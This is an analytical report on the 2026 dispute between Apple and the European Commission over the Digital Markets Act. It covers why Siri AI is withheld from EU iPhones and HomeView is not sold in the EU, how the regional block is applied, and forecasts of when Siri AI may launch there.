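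A related argument is that the law is out of date. Legislators wrote the DMA before AI agents could use people's personal data to act for them, and Szczepanski (2026), in *Siri AI*, sees the dispute as one of the first real tests of whether the law can adapt. Legislators did consider assistants, which have their own category in the DMA and are named in Article 6(7), but the assistants of 2022 mostly set timers and played music. In the Android case, the Commission adapted its approach to agents by adding certification between April and July.

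The Commission changed its approach while the law stayed the same, so it has a good deal of discretion and therefore some responsibility for the result. This counters the argument of the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, who defended the Commission by writing that the demands on Apple came from the law, not the Commission.

Digital rights advocates mostly blame Apple. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the delay "very much a lobbying tactic" in *Apple blames DMA for delaying Siri AI in Europe* and said the problem was Apple's refusal to open its software. The emails to Brussels show that the delay did create pressure, whatever Apple intended. They don't show that Apple's security concern is insincere, since Apple can believe in the concern and also exploit it. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, makes a stronger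 criticism. He says Apple is making an exception to its own long-standing security model to stay relevant in AI. That model depends on extreme control by one company, he argues, and risks collapsing like a Jenga tower when others have to be let in. His argument supports Apple's warning about the danger, but it also implies that Apple's design of Siri AI is part of the cause.

Other critics of Apple argue that users should have the right to choose. Manton Reece, a developer, wants to decide for himself whether ChatGPT can read his iMessage history. FSFE told the General Court that Apple should have to compete on trustworthiness, which would let privacy-minded customers choose Siri AI without imposing it on everyone else. Apple argued in its May response that only the maker of an operating system has the incentive and the means to protect the whole device. Apple does have that incentive, but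 it also has an incentive to favour its own assistant, and outsiders cannot easily tell which has shaped a particular restriction.

The AI companies that would gain most from access to iOS seem to have said little in public about Siri AI. Smaller developers have said more, and some are losing out whichever side is right. Simon B. Støvring, who builds apps in the EU for customers worldwide, finds it difficult to plan new AI features because he can't see what Siri AI already does on its own. FSFE reports that developers who ask Apple for access to iOS features still face uncertainty, delays and refusals, despite the detailed procedure the Commission imposed in 2025.

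## September and early October 2026: iOS 27 ships without Siri AI in the EU

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, with the dispute over access for rivals unresolved. iPhone owners in the EU could install it that day. Those with recent enough phones got many of its new AI features but kept the old Siri.

### What EU iPhones received

iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, as MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) points out. Many Europeans would therefore have missed out on the assistant whatever Apple and the Commission had agreed. Even outside the EU, installing the update did not bring Siri AI at once. Users had to join a waitlist and kept the old Siri until Apple admitted them. Judging from users' posts, Gizmodo put the wait at almost two weeks during developer testing.

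Apple's support page on the new Apple Intelligence features says that EU residents do get the advanced photo-editing tools, a redesigned Image Playground for generating pictures, and new Safari functions such as sorting open tabs by topic. The page also lists features that draw on more private material, including personalised reply suggestions in Mail and Messages. Another feature turns a plain description into a shortcut, a small automation that can run across several apps. Apple mentions no EU exception for any of these.

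People without Siri AI keep the older Writing Tools and the extension that passes questions to ChatGPT. EU users can also install ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as ordinary apps. In *Siri AI in der EU*, Olma (2026) wrote just before the release that a third-party AI subscription and a keyboard app that turns speech into text suited him better than trying to get Siri AI. That combination covers conversation and dictation, but the apps can't search his text messages or operate other apps for him.

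Apple withheld much less this time than in 2024, when EU iPhones went without the whole of Apple Intelligence for five months.

### How Apple decides who is in the EU

The block covers the 27 EU member states, which Apple listed in its June statement, but not Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It is less clear how Apple determines which iPhones to block. It could use the phone's location, the country of the owner's Apple Account, or some combination of the two.

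The best evidence suggests that access depends on the country of the user's account. Olma logged in to the App Store with a US account, and Siri AI appeared on his iPhone in the EU. Forum users in Germany and Belgium reported the same result after the release. They had kept their European main accounts and used American ones only for the App Store, and the Belgian user had left the phone's region set to Belgium. BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* also tells readers that they cannot have an Apple Account in the EU if they want to get Siri AI.

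A commercial blog post, *Why Siri AI Isn't Available in the EU (and What Works)*, says Siri AI works reliably only with a non-EU account on a phone outside the EU. It describes two system services, countryd and eligibilityd, that work out where an iPhone is from its location data, SIM card and nearby Wi-Fi networks, and it calls the account region a weak signal. The September tests contradict the post's claim about when Siri AI works. Apple may check less strictly for Siri AI than for the features it offers only in the EU.

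Apple was similarly lenient in 2024. Its rule for Apple Intelligence, quoted on its support forum in *Apple Intelligence Not Visible After Update (iPhone 15 Pro)*, blocked the features only if the user was in the EU and had an EU account, so users could get them with a non-EU account or by leaving the EU. According to heise online's *Apple devices from China*, Apple's geoblocking was strict at first, but users could soon get around it with a US App Store account.

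It is less certain whether an EU resident can get Siri AI by travelling outside the EU. The 2024 rule would allow it, but Apple has since used a stricter rule for Visited Places, the Maps feature it also withholds from the EU. Apfelpatient reports that an iPhone with an EU account records no places even in Switzerland or the United States, because only the account region counts.

| iPhone owner | Siri AI | Basis |
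|---|---|---|
| In the EU with an EU account | No | Apple's statement |
| In the EU with a US App Store account | Yes | Olma's test and other users' reports |
| Outside the EU with an EU account | Probably not | BGR's account test, although the 2024 rule would have allowed it |
| Visiting the EU with a US account | Probably yes | Apple says Apple Intelligence keeps working on trips abroad |

The last row raises a legal question because the DMA protects users who are "established or located" in the EU, and an American on holiday in Rome is located there. A rival could argue that Siri AI's features are already in use on iPhones in the EU, so Apple owes rivals the same access now. Apple would presumably reply that it doesn't offer Siri AI in the EU and only leaves it running for visitors.

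Few Europeans are likely to find the American account worth the trouble. Olma could still update apps from the German store, but he lost various subscriptions and one-off purchases, and he called the result a glorified test run. Moving one's only account to the United States is worse. In *Die neue Siri AI in der EU*, the AI consultant Januschewsky (2026) reports that three clients asked him about this within two weeks. He advised against it each time because people who change country can lose apps they have paid for.

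Some developers need Siri AI for their work. Noel133708 asked on Apple's developer forum for an approved way to test an iPhone app with the assistant, such as a remote device (*Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*). An Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for interoperability requests. Apple created that form for companies that want access to closed parts of iOS, so it seems an odd place to send someone who only wants to check that an app works with Siri.

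### One owner, two devices

EU residents who own both a Mac and an iPhone can use Siri AI on the Mac but not on the iPhone. The Mac only has to be set to a supported language. If their text messages also arrive on the Mac, they can use Siri AI there to find a restaurant recommendation in a message, but they can't do the same on the iPhone.

The split also removes one of the assistant's selling points. Apple's release announcement (2026) describes a Siri app that syncs conversations across devices, so a user can start one on an iPhone and continue it on a Mac. EU users can't start or continue these conversations on an iPhone.

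iMagazine's *Użytkownicy iPhone'ów w UE poczekają na nową Siri jeszcze miesiące* (2026) calls this division absurd and hard to defend. It is certainly awkward for customers, even if the law explains it.

### Gurman's report of 4 October

Three weeks after the release, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman wrote in his newsletter *Power On* that Siri AI would not reach EU iPhones soon. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Gurman considered a delay of about five months the best possible case. iMagazine gives the same figure and calls it extremely optimistic. Both articles add that Apple and the EU were still discussing how the assistant could comply with the rules.

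Gurman's statements about the continuing talks and the lack of an early launch are the closest to reporting in his newsletter, while the five months are a forecast. He also suspects that Apple is holding Siri AI back partly for strategic reasons, hoping that unhappy European customers will push the Commission to change its position. He sees a parallel with the late arrival of Apple Intelligence. Van Genabith notes that Apple has not confirmed any such strategy.

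Other outlets repeated the opinion in stronger terms. Van Genabith's headline accuses Apple of trying to blackmail the EU, and iMagazine writes of a cold political calculation. The Austrian newspaper Heute reported the day after the newsletter that the talks were stalling. The page title of Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) begins "Brüssel bremst" ("Brussels is applying the brakes"). Such a headline helps Apple if it does want customers to blame the Commission, whoever is right about the law.

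A delay is normally counted from when other customers get the product, in this case 14 September, so the five months would end in mid-February 2027. If Gurman meant five more months from the date of his newsletter, they would end in early March. Van Genabith's article supports both readings, since its text describes a delay of about five months and its page title refers to at least five more months. The headline on the page gives half a year, which would end in early April.

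Mid-February seems the more likely reading because Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones 154 days after its first release, and 154 days from 14 September is 15 February. The match also suggests that Gurman may have taken the figure from the earlier delay, in which case it contains little new information about the talks. By 13 October Apple was describing its work with the EU as constructive, and Schwuchow (2026) took that word as a small sign of hope in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*.

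### Legal constraint

Siri AI's availability in the EU follows the Commission's list of designated services, and iPhone owners in neighbouring countries outside the EU apparently have the assistant too. This is very nearly what we would expect if the DMA is keeping Siri AI off EU iPhones, since the assistant would then be missing where the interoperability duty applies and available everywhere else.

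The law should also have kept back other new features that use the same kind of access, but Apple seems to have released two of them in the EU, so the law explains Apple's choices less well here. One feature suggests replies based on the user's messages, and a rival could ask under Article 6(7) to offer its own suggestions in the same way. The other builds shortcuts that act in several apps, and a rival could make a similar request for it. Apple may have judged that a rival would gain little from such narrow functions, whereas equal access to everything Siri AI can do would let a competitor replace Apple's assistant.

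The legal explanation accounts well for where Siri AI is missing, but Apple still had to decide how much legal risk to take. The legal explanation also explains little about how long the delay will last, because Apple could have sought clarity through a specification decision.

### Pressure on Brussels

If Apple is using the delay as a bargaining tool, we would expect it to draw attention to the loss and make clear who is to blame. Its June statement did both, starting with the words "Due to DMA" in the title. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the unusually sharp press release more remarkable than the delay itself, and read it as an early attempt to control how people would understand the dispute. Notebookcheck accused Apple of using the delay as leverage in the title of its article, *Apple uses Siri AI as anti-EU propaganda, wants to force DMA exemption*.

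Some customers reacted in line with this theory and sent Commission officials angry emails in the summer. Other reactions were milder. In the comments under MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026), one European reader welcomed the delay because everything Apple had shown looked useless, and another hated missing out. Januschewsky's clients wanted a way around the block, and he doesn't report any of them asking whom to complain to. Olma sided more with Apple and called it intolerable that the DMA would open the same deep iOS functions to competing assistants. These are a handful of people who follow Apple closely, so we can infer little from them about the average iPhone owner.

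Apple's release of the other AI features counts somewhat against the theory. If Apple had wanted to cause as much anger as possible, it could have withheld the photo tools too, as it withheld all its AI features in 2024. But withholding only the feature most prominent in its advertising is roughly what Apple would do if it wanted to apply pressure at the lowest cost, since Europeans would still have some reason to buy a new phone.

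Apple doesn't publish iPhone sales for the EU, so it is hard to tell how much the tactic costs the company. The nearest evidence is a headline listed alongside MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026), which reports that iPhone 18 Pro sales surged in China, where Siri AI is unavailable, and fell in the United States and Japan. Prices, exchange rates and local competitors also affect sales, but these figures give no sign that customers refuse to buy an iPhone without the new assistant. If Europeans behave the same way, Apple can wait without losing many sales, but it also has less customer frustration to direct at Brussels.

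The evidence is consistent with a bargaining strategy but does not prove one. Apple would have had a legal reason to withhold Siri AI even if it did not want to influence the Commission, and it would have publicly blamed the law either way. Evidence that Apple rejected a workable way to comply because it preferred to see the rule changed would support the theory, but too little about the talks is public to tell whether this has happened.

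### An unfinished assistant

Apple might also have blamed the law to cover for a product that wasn't ready. Siri AI shows signs of an early release. Apple shipped it as a beta in English only, and Christoffel (2026) notes in *Here are the requirements to get Siri AI in iOS 27* that it doesn't yet run on the HomePod speaker or Apple TV. Apple also sets daily limits on requests that use its server models. In November, it let subscribers to its iCloud+ storage service raise their Siri AI limits in many but not all countries, without giving a reason, according to AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026).

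None of this explains why the iPhone has Siri AI in London but not in Dublin. If the assistant weren't ready for release, Apple would have held it back in the United States as well, or at least kept it off Macs in the EU. A shortage of server capacity is a slightly better explanation, because leaving out EU iPhones greatly reduces demand, but Apple could have managed demand in the EU with the waitlist and daily limits it already had.

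The most plausible version of this argument concerns language support. Apple promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October. German and Italian were not on that list, although the other Apple Intelligence features support both. Dutch, Danish and Swedish were not on it either, and Polish and Greek are missing both from it and from the languages the other features support. A German who wants to speak German to Siri AI would therefore have to wait even without the DMA, but can already use it in English on a Mac. Apple could have offered English on EU iPhones on the same terms.

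The delay affects more people as Siri AI supports more languages. In September, it mostly affected Europeans who were willing to use an assistant in English. With support for French, Portuguese and Spanish, it also affects most owners of compatible iPhones in France, Portugal and Spain. Apple's choice to wait is therefore harder to present as harmless in those countries than in Germany or Italy.

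One important piece, the Trusted System Agent, is unfinished. Siri AI works without it outside the EU, but under the Commission's reading of the law, Apple cannot launch in the EU until rivals have some form of equal access, so the missing software is part of the legal problem.

### China and Japan

On release day, *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (Holt, 2026) named the EU and China as places where Apple still had problems to sort out. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) had covered both delays in June. Apple is withholding much more in mainland China, where, according to its support page, customers get none of the new Apple Intelligence features while it "works through regulatory requirements". That phrase does not identify the law, but the requirements probably include China's rules on generative AI, under which companies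 must register such services with the authorities before offering them to the public.

Apple also enforces the Chinese block differently. A device bought in mainland China doesn't get the features, even with a foreign account. A device bought elsewhere loses them only if it is in mainland China and its owner has a Chinese account.

| | EU | Mainland China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI on iPhones | No | No | Yes, with Japanese promised for October |
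| Siri AI on Macs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other new Apple Intelligence features | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main test for the block | Apparently the account | Where the owner bought the device | No block |
| Stated reason | The DMA | Unspecified regulatory requirements | None needed |

In China, Apple withholds the features on both phones and laptops, as one would expect if the obstacle is the AI itself, because a rule about what a language model may generate for the public applies equally to both. In the EU, the block depends on the operating system.

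Japan has a similar law, the Mobile Software Competition Act, which took full effect in December 2025. It requires Apple to let other companies' apps use iPhone functions as effectively as Apple's own apps do. Yet Apple's release announcement mentions no restriction for Japan, and Apple promised to support Japanese among the first languages after English. A duty to share access is evidently not enough by itself to make Apple withhold the assistant.

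The Japanese act expressly lets Apple restrict access to protect cybersecurity, users' personal information or minors, if it cannot easily do so in another way. Article 6(7) of the DMA mentions only integrity, which the Commission interpreted strictly in March 2025. Apple can therefore launch Siri AI in Japan and argue afterwards about what a rival may read. The text of the law partly supports its position there, while its case in the EU would be weaker.

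This supports Apple's complaint that the Commission's interpretation matters more than the general idea of interoperability. It doesn't show that Japan has solved the problem, since an assistant from OpenAI or Anthropic may have no more access to users' messages there than in Germany. If a rival demands that access under the Japanese act, Apple will have to explain there too why its own assistant can be trusted with messages but the rival's can't.

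## Mid-October to December 2026: HomeView withheld and talks continue

On 13 October 2026, nine days after Gurman's newsletter, Apple announced HomeView, a smart home display built around Siri AI, and said it would not sell the device in the European Union. Until then, the dispute had only kept software off devices that Europeans could still buy. AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) calls this the first time the dispute has affected Apple's hardware.

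### What HomeView is and where Apple sells it

HomeView has a 7-inch screen attached to a domed speaker. A second model hangs on a wall, and both cost $299 in the United States. According to Apple's press release, people can use HomeView to play music, make FaceTime calls, monitor their home and control smart home accessories. It recognises up to six people by their faces and shows each their own apps, messages and calendar. Siri AI answers questions on HomeView, including about what is on the screen, and users can continue the conversation on a phone or computer.

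MacDailyNews' *Apple HomeView available today* (2026), a copy of Apple's update, lists seven countries where sales began on 13 November: Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. La Rocco adds in *Smart-Home-Zentrale* that customers in South Africa could pre-order from authorised dealers. Levytam notes in *Apple HomeView Smart Display Now Available for $299* (2026) that Siri AI was still in beta on the device at launch.

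English is widely used in all seven countries, and Siri AI runs in English on HomeView, according to Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026). The list leaves out Japan, where Apple doesn't withhold Siri AI, and Switzerland, where the DMA doesn't apply. Germans and Italians would therefore probably have had to wait for HomeView even without the dispute. Ireland was the EU country most likely to get it in the first round. The dispute may have cost Apple few HomeView sales so far, but the loss will grow if Apple adds other countries and still leaves out the EU.

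### Does HomeView need Siri AI on the iPhone?

Apple's stated reason for withholding HomeView, quoted by Olma (2026) in *Welcome Apple HomeView*, is that "Siri AI is currently unavailable in iOS in the EU". This doesn't seem to fully explain the decision, because HomeView is useful even without Siri AI on the owner's phone. Apple says in its press release that HomeView has its own Siri AI, so people without an iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence still get general answers, natural conversation and better music search. For example, someone in London with an iPhone 14, which can't run Siri AI, can still talk to the assistant on HomeView.

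In the table below, the first two columns come from Apple's description and from La Rocco, and the third is an inference.

| What HomeView does | What it needs | Could it work with an EU iPhone? |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and use by several people | A compatible iPhone or iPad with current software | Yes |
| General questions, conversation and music search | Siri AI on HomeView itself | Yes, if Apple allowed it |
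| Shows a person's own messages, calendar and reminders | The person's face, and their paired iPhone or iPad nearby and recently unlocked | Yes |
| Uses private messages to answer questions, and acts across apps | An iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence, presumably with Siri AI | No |

An iPhone owner in Dublin is in much the same position as the Londoner with the iPhone 14. Apple could have sold HomeView in the EU without the functions in the last row. It already offers Siri AI on Macs there, and the Commission's list of designated services includes neither the Mac's software nor HomeView's.

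Olma at first thought Apple was right, because he would rather have no device than one with most of its functions cut. He then objected that the problem was "by design", because Apple chose a software architecture that amounts to a sales ban on its own hardware. Apple is responsible for that choice. It had known for at least four months before announcing HomeView that EU iPhones would lack Siri AI, and it sells the Apple Watch in the EU without the assistant. It also introduced a new Apple TV and HomePod mini on 13 October. Schwuchow writes that Apple markets that day's products quite differently in the EU, because Siri AI is the main selling point in the United States, so Apple can evidently sell home devices to Europeans without making the assistant the main attraction.

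It doesn't follow that Apple designed HomeView to put pressure on Brussels. A shared display is more useful if each person can ask it about their own messages and appointments, and Apple would have wanted that feature in every country. It may also have feared that a reduced version would disappoint buyers. But reviewers seem to have liked the device better than its assistant. A headline listed alongside Levytam's article sums up the reviews as "Strong Hardware, Mixed Verdicts on Siri".

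Apple may have had another legal reason, which it didn't give. Even without Siri AI, HomeView would have been open to interoperability claims under Article 6(7), which protects makers of hardware as well as software. If HomeView can show an owner's messages whenever their iPhone is nearby and unlocked, a company such as Amazon could ask for the same connection for its own displays. The Commission's first decision of March 2025 already requires Apple to open iPhone notifications and pairing to other companies' devices.

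### Why hardware widens the dispute

Apple can add a missing feature later to iPhones people already own, but a lost hardware sale is harder to recover. Someone in Ireland who wants a smart display this winter can buy one from Amazon or Google, and may keep it for years and add accessories that work with it. Apple therefore loses sales in the EU by waiting, even if nobody there refuses to buy an iPhone because of Siri AI.

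Withholding HomeView is only a mild test of Open Web Advocacy's argument that Apple won't endanger profitable sales. The EU revenue Apple has given up would have come from a new $299 accessory, which it would probably have offered in very few EU countries at first, and it still sells the iPhone in all 27.

HomeView also makes the dispute easier for the public to see. A missing assistant is hard to notice for someone who has never used it, but it is easy to see that a product is on sale in Belfast and not in Dublin. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Streit um KI-Datenschutz*, a report from the news agency dpa published on the day of the announcement, attributed HomeView's absence to a dispute with the Commission over data protection. That is closer to Apple's description of the conflict than to the Commission's, which is about competition.

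### Apple's wording in June and October

Apple was much friendlier to the EU in the October note than it had been in June. In June its headline began with "Due to DMA", it wrote that regulators had accepted none of its solutions, and Federighi accused them of a "refusal to engage constructively". In October Apple said it was "working constructively with the EU" to try to find a way forward. It blamed nobody in the note and did not mention the DMA, privacy or security.

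Schwuchow took this as a small sign of hope, but less had changed than the two texts suggest. Cook and Virkkunen had spoken on 30 June, and the next day iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) already used the friendlier word in its headline. Even in early June, eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* (2026) summarised Apple's position as months spent looking for a way forward. Apple also promised very little in the new sentence. It wrote only of an "attempt" and gave no timeline, as Charlton (2026) points out in *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union*. The German version that La Rocco quotes sounds a little more hopeful than the English, because it leaves out the attempt and says Apple is working with the EU "to find a solution".

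The two texts also served different purposes. In June Apple issued a separate statement to explain why a major feature would be missing, so it had reason to argue its case. In October it added a note to the small print of a product launch, where a dispute with regulators would have distracted from the product. The change in wording may reflect real progress, but Apple could have written the same sentence if there had been none.

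### The app-store settlement

By October, Apple and the Commission had apparently ended another long dispute under the DMA, over app stores and fees. Apple announced the new terms on 18 August, and they took effect on 1 October. Apple (2026) writes in the announcement that the changes "resolve" its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution (apps installed from outside the App Store).

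All developers who distribute apps in the EU now have the same terms. Apple dropped its fee per installation and takes a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside the App Store. It takes 26% on sales through its own payment system, or 15% from the large majority of developers, and less if the developer uses another payment method. More kinds of organisation, including venture-funded companies, universities and non-profits, can run an alternative app store or offer apps on the web.

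*Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026) concludes that the fight appears to be over. *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the result as a retreat by Apple. The word "resolve" is Apple's, but *Avrupa Birliği Apple'ın değişikliklerinden memnun* (Küstür, 2026) reports that the EU also views the new terms favourably.

Apple does not mention Siri AI in the announcement. Schwuchow makes the connection in mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2 November 2026), where he writes that the settlement was probably the breakthrough, but he gives no source. The timing also offers little support. In late August, after Apple had announced the new terms, the Commission still rejected extra time for Siri AI as illegal in its information for citizens online.

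The settlement shows that the two sides can reach an agreement after years of fines and public accusations. But a commission rate is easier to negotiate than access to messages, because the two sides can settle on a rate between their proposals. The more useful precedent may be Notarization, a safeguard that Apple kept. Every app distributed outside the App Store must still pass this basic review of whether it works and whether it poses a serious threat. Apple could argue that if it may check a game from another store, it should be able to check an assistant that reads people's messages. The Commission could answer that the proviso to Article 6(7) is narrower than the DMA's rule on outside apps.

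### Kirchner's report and the iOS 27.5 guess

Schwuchow's November article also reports that the German journalist Malte Kirchner said on his podcast *Apfelfunk* that the situation was "more optimistic" than the footnote about HomeView suggested. Kirchner said he had learned this on the sidelines of an Apple event the week before. The article doesn't identify his source. It may well have been someone from Apple, who would know what the company had offered but would also have a reason to reassure European customers.

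Kirchner's remark, as Schwuchow reports it, includes no date, technical design or concession by either side. It is consistent with the October note, but if both came from Apple, they are not independent signs of progress. A similar remark from a Commission official, or from an AI company that had tested access to iOS, would be much stronger evidence.

Schwuchow guesses that Siri AI will reach EU iPhones in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5. He had made the same guess on 13 October, before Kirchner's remark. He bases it partly on Apple Intelligence, which arrived in the EU in spring 2025 with iOS 18.4. He also points out that Siri AI is still in beta, and he expects the finished version in the spring. He thinks Apple always intended to launch the finished assistant in the EU and used the EU as a scapegoat while it completed the product.

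But Apple already lets Mac owners in the EU use the beta, and unlike in 2024, it has not named a month for the iPhone launch. Spring 2027 fits Gurman's best case of about five months, but this agreement is little extra evidence if both men had the same earlier delay in mind.

Schwuchow argues more convincingly that Apple could launch without certain extras, as Google does with some Gemini features. HomeView shows that such a version is technically possible. Customers whose phones are too old for the full assistant can already use a form of Siri AI that answers general questions and holds a conversation without access to anyone's messages. On an EU iPhone, that version would give rivals much less to claim under Article 6(7), though they could still ask for their own wake phrase or button.

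### The position in early December

In early December, Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU, and Apple still did not sell HomeView there. Apple's newsroom lists an expansion of the assistant to more languages on 26 October, which made the difference in availability between the Mac and the iPhone matter to more Europeans. Apple's archive lists no EU launch up to 18 November.

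Thesis9 last edited its account of the dispute on 19 November and published it on 5 December. The account gives both sides' positions much as they were in June.

Neither side had announced a new proposal for rivals' access, and the Commission had not announced a specification procedure for AI assistants on iOS. No one had reported a test version of iOS 27 with Siri AI switched on for EU accounts. Such a version would probably be the first public sign of a launch, because Apple usually tests iOS updates for several weeks before releasing them. For a launch in mid-February, the early end of Gurman's best case, the test version would have to appear by about January.
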